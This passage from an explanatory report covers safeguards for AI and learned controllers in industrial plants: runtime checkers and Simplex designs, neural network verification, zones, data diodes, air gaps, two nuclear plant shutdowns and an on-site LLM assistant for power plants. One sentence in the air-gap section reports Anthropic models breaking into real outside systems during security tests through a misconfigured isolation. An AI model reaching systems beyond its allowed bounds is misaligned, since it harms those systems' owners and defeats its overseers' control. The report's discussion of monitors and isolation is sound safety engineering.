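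This removes the need to verify the backup, but the check still depends on an accurate forecast of how the aircraft or plant will respond. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews methods for deciding when to switch and concludes that they are limited by how well engineers can describe the conditions from which the backup can recover. In some chemical reactors, for example, shutting off the feed doesn't stop a runaway reaction. The monitor would have to act long before the reaction runs away, and the plant would still need physical protection such as a relief valve.

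### The cost of needless interventions

A checker that intervenes too often can lose the trust of the people it protects. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only with less than 1.5 seconds left.

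Needless interventions also waste the benefits of the advanced controller. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the neural network and retrains it during operation so that it gives fewer unsafe commands. The retrained network may make new mistakes, but the monitor still checks it.

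Hobbs and colleagues advise engineers to ask first whether a simple controller would be good enough, because a checker adds cost and parts that can fail. The formula alone would be good enough for the tank, and an owner who used only that would not need to switch between controllers. Driverless cars still need learned vision, so making their checkers less cautious is more useful.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to do this by letting the checker use some of the learned system's output. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a learned system drives the car and a safety layer looks for obstacles that it has missed. The safety layer applies geometric rules to lidar readings, which are distances measured with laser pulses. It is sure to detect an obstacle if:

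height ≥ k × distance + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the software. This formula gives a speed below which the car can always stop in time. But the safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for an obstacle that is safely off to one side.

In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer also receives the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores those further away. Bansal and colleagues allow this because lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's results. They don't let the safety layer use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because a single error could then affect both the detector and the safety layer.

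The safety layer can also send the position of a missed obstacle back to the learned system, which then proposes a new path. The car brakes only if the new path fails the check too. Vyas and colleagues similarly recommend telling language-model agents in process plants which limit a rejected proposal broke, by how much and with which actuator, because the agents then find an acceptable action much faster.

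Bansal and colleagues tested the lane estimates in a driving simulator. They made the learned system miss every obstacle by replaying commands it had given on an empty road. They ran each case ten times.

| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
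| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car stopped safely under both Simplex designs. Each run ended when the car stopped, so it never finished its route. In a separate simulator where the learned system could plan a new path, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested the two kinds of communication together.

The safety guarantee assumes that the sensors work, the lane estimates are correct and obstacles are stationary or moving away. It would not have covered the woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe, because she was walking across the road.

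The assumption about lanes is also weaker than it looks. In these tests, a single network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar, so glare could spoil both at once. Suppose wrong lanes alone cause an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and wrong lanes mislead the safety layer half the time. If both fail, the paper's formulas give a 92% chance of an accident with no safety layer, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call this extra risk marginal because a car with wrong lane estimates is already in danger, but it is marginal only if wrong lanes rarely mislead the safety layer.

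### Proving that a neural network obeys a rule

Another option is to prove that the learned controller itself never gives a dangerous command. Suppose a very small network sets the tank's inflow like this:

inflow = 0.02 − 0.01 × a + 0.005 × b

Here a is the level minus 3, b is the level minus 4, and the network replaces either value with zero if it is negative. The owner wants proof that the inflow never exceeds 0.02 m³ per second when the level is between 3 and 5 m.

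A verifier first works out the range of each part. Over these levels, a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so the inflow can't exceed 0.02 − 0 + 0.005 = 0.025. That bound is too high to prove the rule, but no level makes a equal 0 and b equal 1 at once. The verifier therefore splits the range at 4 m. From 3 to 4 m, b is zero and the inflow is at most 0.02. From 4 to 5 m, a is at least 1 and the inflow is at most 0.015. Together, these bounds prove the rule for every level in the range, including untested ones.

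A larger network may need an enormous number of splits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on standard problems. The table shows how the problems change with network size.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifiers had to prove or disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays safe from every state within set bounds |
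| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about which turn to advise |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The answer stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The answer stays the same after small changes to selected pixels |

The best verifier solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. The runner-up solved 3,108, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. When researchers first checked the collision avoidance networks, some proofs took days and others never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

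The competition's problems have to suit the tools and the time available, so the high score doesn't mean that 94% of useful properties are provable. Even networks trained to make verification easier can be hard to verify. In one set of 60,000 checks on image classifiers, 5% were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, and for one network 14% were. That network classified 85% of images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 60% that small changes wouldn't affect the answer.

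Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to back up a claimed violation. Most of these cases came from one early prototype, but the winner also had one. An owner who relies on a proof for a safety function should therefore have a second, independent tool check it.

For large vision networks, the proofs' narrow coverage is a bigger problem than the time they take. A proof that tiny changes in colour don't affect the estimated level doesn't cover foam, which can change thousands of pixels by a large amount. Verification is more useful for a small controller with a few measured inputs, because its owner can state the dangerous conditions as numbers. Such a controller might also serve as the backup in a Simplex design. But proving that a whole control loop is safe also requires a model of the plant. If the proof assumes that water always leaves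 the tank at 0.02 m³ per second, it no longer applies once someone closes the outlet.

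## Isolation, one-way links and air gaps

A checker limits which commands a plant will carry out. An owner can also limit where commands come from by removing or restricting connections between the control system and other networks. The strictest version is an air gap, where the control system has no outside network connection. Engineers mostly use these measures against intruders, but isolation also prevents some accidents, because a setpoint that someone sends by mistake travels over the same connections as a malicious one.

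### Four degrees of separation

In the mildest form of isolation, engineers group equipment with similar needs into zones, often following the Purdue levels, and allow only listed kinds of traffic between them. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2026 with seven partner agencies, gives the example of a sensor that may communicate only with its own controller. It also advises owners against giving monitoring and business systems direct control over equipment. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, explains that a network divided this way blocks a device's built-in AI from communicating outside its zone unless a rule allows it.

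A rule that allows traffic doesn't check whether the values in it are sensible. If the tank's overnight optimiser has permission to write setpoints, a setpoint of 4.6 m gets through as easily as one of 3 m. NCSC therefore recommends also checking at the boundary that values are within expected limits. A permitted range of 2 to 4 m would stop the 4.6 m setpoint, but not a setpoint of 2 m on the night before a heatwave.

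A one-way link lets data leave the plant but lets nothing in. The strongest kind is a data diode, typically a light source on the plant's side and a receiver on the other, with no path back. A firewall can do nearly the same job, but someone can change its settings by mistake, whereas no setting can reverse a diode. With a diode, however, the plant never gets confirmation that its data arrived.

A physically separate protection system, such as the tank's trip, has no network link to the controller, while a full air gap disconnects the whole control system from outside networks.

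| Accident | Zones | Outward one-way link | Separate protection system | Full air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended command from outside | Blocked unless a rule allows it | Blocked | Command arrives, but the trip limits the harm | Blocked |
| Faulty remote update | Blocked unless a rule allows it | Blocked | Controller may fail, but the trip keeps its own software | Blocked, unless someone carries it in |
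| Lost or slow cloud connection | Not prevented | Can't affect control, which gets nothing from the cloud | Trip works without the cloud | No connection to lose |
| Error that crosses between sites | Blocked unless a rule allows it | Can't enter, but wrong data can still leave | Each site keeps its own trip | Can't cross by network |

A full air gap protects only slightly better against accidents than an outward one-way link, which already blocks every incoming command and update. The main difference is that an air gap also blocks outgoing data. This protects secrecy and stops a wrong reading at one plant from misleading a planner who manages ten others.

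### Sending data out without a way back in

Many AI services run in a supplier's cloud and need the plant's data. CISA and its partners advise owners to push out the data, or just a summary of it, without giving the AI system persistent access to the control network. Where data goes on to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer through an intermediate store that logs what passes. NCSC describes a similar arrangement where the plant copies its archive of readings to a buffer network and office systems query the copy.

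A plant that pushes data out may still have a two-way link, because on an ordinary network a connection that the plant opens can also carry a reply. A cloud model could receive the tank's level and send back a new setpoint. To rule this out, the owner needs a data diode or a controller that ignores replies.

Without a return path, the model can only advise, which rules out accidents in which the plant depends on a distant computer. Suppose a cloud-based controller sends the tank's PLC a new inflow setting every ten seconds, and the connection fails while the inlet is fully open. If the PLC keeps using the last command, the water rises from 3 m to the rim in eleven minutes unless the trip acts. If the PLC returns to the original formula after 30 seconds without a command, the water rises only about 9 cm before the valve starts to close. CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to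 have a fallback of this kind, either to conventional automation or to manual control.

A slow connection can be harder to detect than a lost one, because commands keep arriving. If each command is based on a reading from a minute earlier, the water may have risen 18 cm since then. The PLC can detect the delay if every command includes the time of the reading it is based on.

### Two reactor shutdowns

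Two incidents at US nuclear plants, neither involving AI or an attack, show what isolation can and can't prevent.

On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) reports that the update forced one reactor into a 48-hour emergency shutdown. According to the *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (NRC, 2008), the reactor lost its supply of feedwater, which replaces the water that boils away, and shut down automatically when the water level fell too low. Emergency pumps restored the level after it had dropped to about 2.3 m above the fuel.

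The NRC's report dates from the day of the shutdown, when the cause was still under investigation, so the link to the update comes from later accounts. Nuclear Engineering International also describes the shutdown as an unintended consequence of the update. In response, engineers cut all physical connections between the control and business networks, according to Dark Reading's *Hacking Nukes*. If the update was the cause, separating the networks earlier would have prevented the shutdown.

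On 19 August 2006, operators at Browns Ferry in Alabama shut down a reactor by hand after both of its water-circulation pumps stopped. NRC (2007) reports that excessive traffic on the plant's own network had locked up the controllers of both pumps. Every device on such a network has to read each broadcast message, even one meant for another device, and too many messages can make it freeze. A water-treatment controller built from two redundant PLCs failed at the same time. Investigators couldn't establish whether it had caused the excess traffic or failed because of it, though information from its supplier suggested that it failed because of the traffic.

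An air gap around the whole plant would probably not have helped. The owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor, and its longer-term remedy was a firewall for each vulnerable controller to limit incoming traffic. Separation inside the plant also matters for AI systems that only read data, because a system that requests readings too often could overload an old controller. CISA and its partners limit data collection to 80% of the network's capacity in their example of an AI system that predicts generator failures.

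### GE Vernova's assistant at two gas power plants

An owner that won't send data out can run a language model on site. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe an assistant that their employer, the turbine maker GE Vernova, has deployed at two gas power plants. When a turbine trips, engineers look for the cause by tracing the signal that caused the trip backwards through the controller's logic, which can take hours, and comparing the possible causes with recorded measurements. The assistant does the tracing and explains the result.

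The plants prohibit operational data from leaving the site, so all the software, including the model and database, runs on a single server there. The assistant can read from the alarm system and the archive of measurements, but it can't write to the control system. A wrong answer therefore can't move a valve, but it could lead engineers to investigate the wrong cause while the real fault remains.

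The controller's logic consists of tens of thousands of small blocks connected by named signals. One block might output "true" when A or D is true, B is false and C is true. Engineers usually exchange this logic as a PDF, which for one controller ran to 6,979 pages. Fu and Gabriel's team first turned each page into an image and used a model that handles both images and text to list the blocks and connections.

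A 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 gave results that looked plausible for individual pages but were poor for the full document. Of the blocks it listed, 97% were real, but only 51% of the connections were. If errors were independent, a chain of five listed connections would be entirely correct only about 3% of the time. The model copied just 36% of the blocks' equations exactly, and its errors included leaving out the word "not", which can reverse a condition.

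The document caused much of the trouble. About 65% of the pages weren't diagrams, and the model reported blocks and signals on them that didn't exist. Printed labels often differed from the controller's internal names. Many connections also ran from one page to another, and the model processed only one page at a time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on a sample of 100 pages, with a connection precision of 0.24. A newer model might read each page better, but it would still need a way to match the labels and follow connections across pages.

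The team then asked the plant's control engineers where the PDF came from, and learned that the software used to write the logic could export it as a table. Each row gives one input or output of a block and explicitly lists what it connects to. Ordinary software turned the table's 168,220 rows into a searchable map of the controller in under ten seconds, whereas the PDF had taken 3.1 hours on four high-end processors. Mapping all seven controllers at one plant took less than 30 seconds on a laptop.

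The team also replaced a language-model agent that chose how to search the map. Users' questions fell into eight types, such as what feeds a signal or how two blocks are connected, so engineers could write a fixed search for each. Fu and Gabriel compared the two designs on 40 questions, with the same language model and three runs per question.

| | Agent plans the search | Fixed searches |
|---|---|---|
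| Average score for correct answers | 85% | 94% |
| Typical response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Overlap between results when repeated | 61% | 100% |

The agent sometimes answered without searching. In the final design, simple rules identify the type of question, and the language model does so only when the rules fail. If the model classifies a question as unsupported, the assistant doesn't answer it. Fixed software then finds the named signal or block, runs the search and draws the diagram. One short name appeared in more than 150 places in a single controller, so the software asks the user which block they mean when a name is ambiguous. The language model then explains the result in words but can't change the diagram, so an engineer can compare the explanation with the diagram.

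In Fu and Gabriel's example, the model describes inputs with names such as TNK14HR1 as tank level and pressure indicators. They are more likely settings for the turbine's speed, judging by GE's usual naming. The diagram would still be correct, and an engineer who knows the turbine would probably notice the mistake.

The example is a trip in October 2025. The assistant traced the trip signal to a mismatch between the commanded and measured positions of a valve that releases air from the compressor. A separate tool's analysis of archived measurements showed that the command fell from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had stuck. Fu and Gabriel ran this analysis after the trip, which is the only real incident they report. The questions in the 40-question test all concerned the logic around one alarm, and another language model scored the answers. The evidence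 that fixed searches are faster and more consistent is good, but it doesn't show how much the assistant helps engineers in practice.

### What gets past an air gap

Isolating a network can't correct the errors of a model already running inside it. If the tank's camera-based estimator misreads foam, it will do so with or without an internet connection.

People can also carry bad advice across a gap. An operator who reads a recommendation on an office computer and types the setpoint into the control system connects the two networks in a way a firewall can't inspect. The advice may come from an unapproved system, since Food Engineering reports that well-meaning employees sometimes consult public chatbots about improving a control system. A range check in the PLC would still catch an absurd setpoint, because it applies to typed values too.

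An isolated model is also more likely to become outdated, since its supplier can't update it remotely or see that its accuracy is falling. GE Vernova's team rebuilds the map from a new export whenever engineers change the control logic. If someone forgot to do this, the assistant would follow the old map and report connections that no longer exist.

Maintenance brings in laptops, memory sticks and replacement parts. NCSC warns that an infected laptop can spread malicious software through a production network, and the Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap on a flash drive to reach Iran's nuclear programme. Maintenance can also introduce accidental errors this way. A technician who restores the tank's controller from an old laptop might bring back a formula written for the previous, smaller inlet valve.

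Some supposed air gaps don't exist. Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone (2015), in *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities*, call it a "pervading myth" that nuclear plants are completely cut off from the internet. They found that contractors and other outside companies had sometimes installed connections that were undocumented or later forgotten. NCSC adds that a radio link inside a plant may be missing from the network diagram.

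An owner has to verify that a control network is isolated. In September 2026, Anthropic described four security tests in which its models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had left supposedly offline test environments connected to the internet. It believes the intended isolation would have prevented all four incidents. A plant's staff can check isolation by trying to reach a harmless outside address from the control network, and by trying again after every change. Even if the attempt fails, another device may have its own connection, so NCSC also recommends continuously monitoring the traffic within and between zones.

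### What isolation costs

Isolation can remove monitoring that would have prevented an accident. A supplier that monitors 200 similar pumps may recognise a failing bearing that the staff of one plant have never seen. The supplier can still do this over an outward one-way link, but not across a full air gap. NCSC notes that cutting some data flows could itself create unsafe conditions, and it recommends deciding in advance which ones must continue when a site disconnects in an emergency. Isolation also limited GE Vernova's project, because site policies don't let the assistant send usage data to a central service. Fu and Gabriel don't report whether the assistant has made operators faster or kept the plants running for longer.

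Repairs take longer when the supplier has to travel to the plant. Suppose the tank's trip develops a fault four times a year, and the owner keeps the tank in service during repairs. If the supplier can diagnose and fix each fault remotely in one hour, the tank has no trip for 4 hours a year. If a technician needs 12 hours to arrive and fix each fault, the tank has no trip for 48 hours a year. If a learned controller lets the water reach the trip level once a month, the tank would overflow during repairs about once in 180 years with remote repair and once in 15 years with site visits. The owner could avoid this risk by taking the tank out of service during repairs or fitting a second trip, but both cost money.

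Isolation also slows software updates, which protects a plant from a faulty update like CrowdStrike's but delays fixes for known faults. Baylon and colleagues found that nuclear plants already struggled to install software fixes, mainly because staff feared breaking a working system and owners did not want to stop the plant.

These drawbacks create pressure to connect isolated systems. Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), lists remote access, outside support and data sharing as reasons connections to control systems are increasing. AI is another reason, because some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without a continuous connection, and to keep the ability to turn off its AI features.

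Temporary access is often a reasonable compromise. NCSC recommends opening a connection only when someone needs it and closing it afterwards. If a supplier needs two hours a month, the connection is open for 24 hours a year, or about 0.3% of the time, and staff can watch the process during those hours. A mistaken command can arrive while the connection is open, so the owner still needs the range check and the trip.

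Staff at a plant that normally runs with outside connections should also practise running it without them. NCSC asks owners to write an isolation plan and test it regularly, because a control system may depend on an outside service without anyone knowing. For the tank, staff could unplug the outside connection for a day and confirm that the level stays near 3 m, the alarms still sound and the float switch still closes the second valve.
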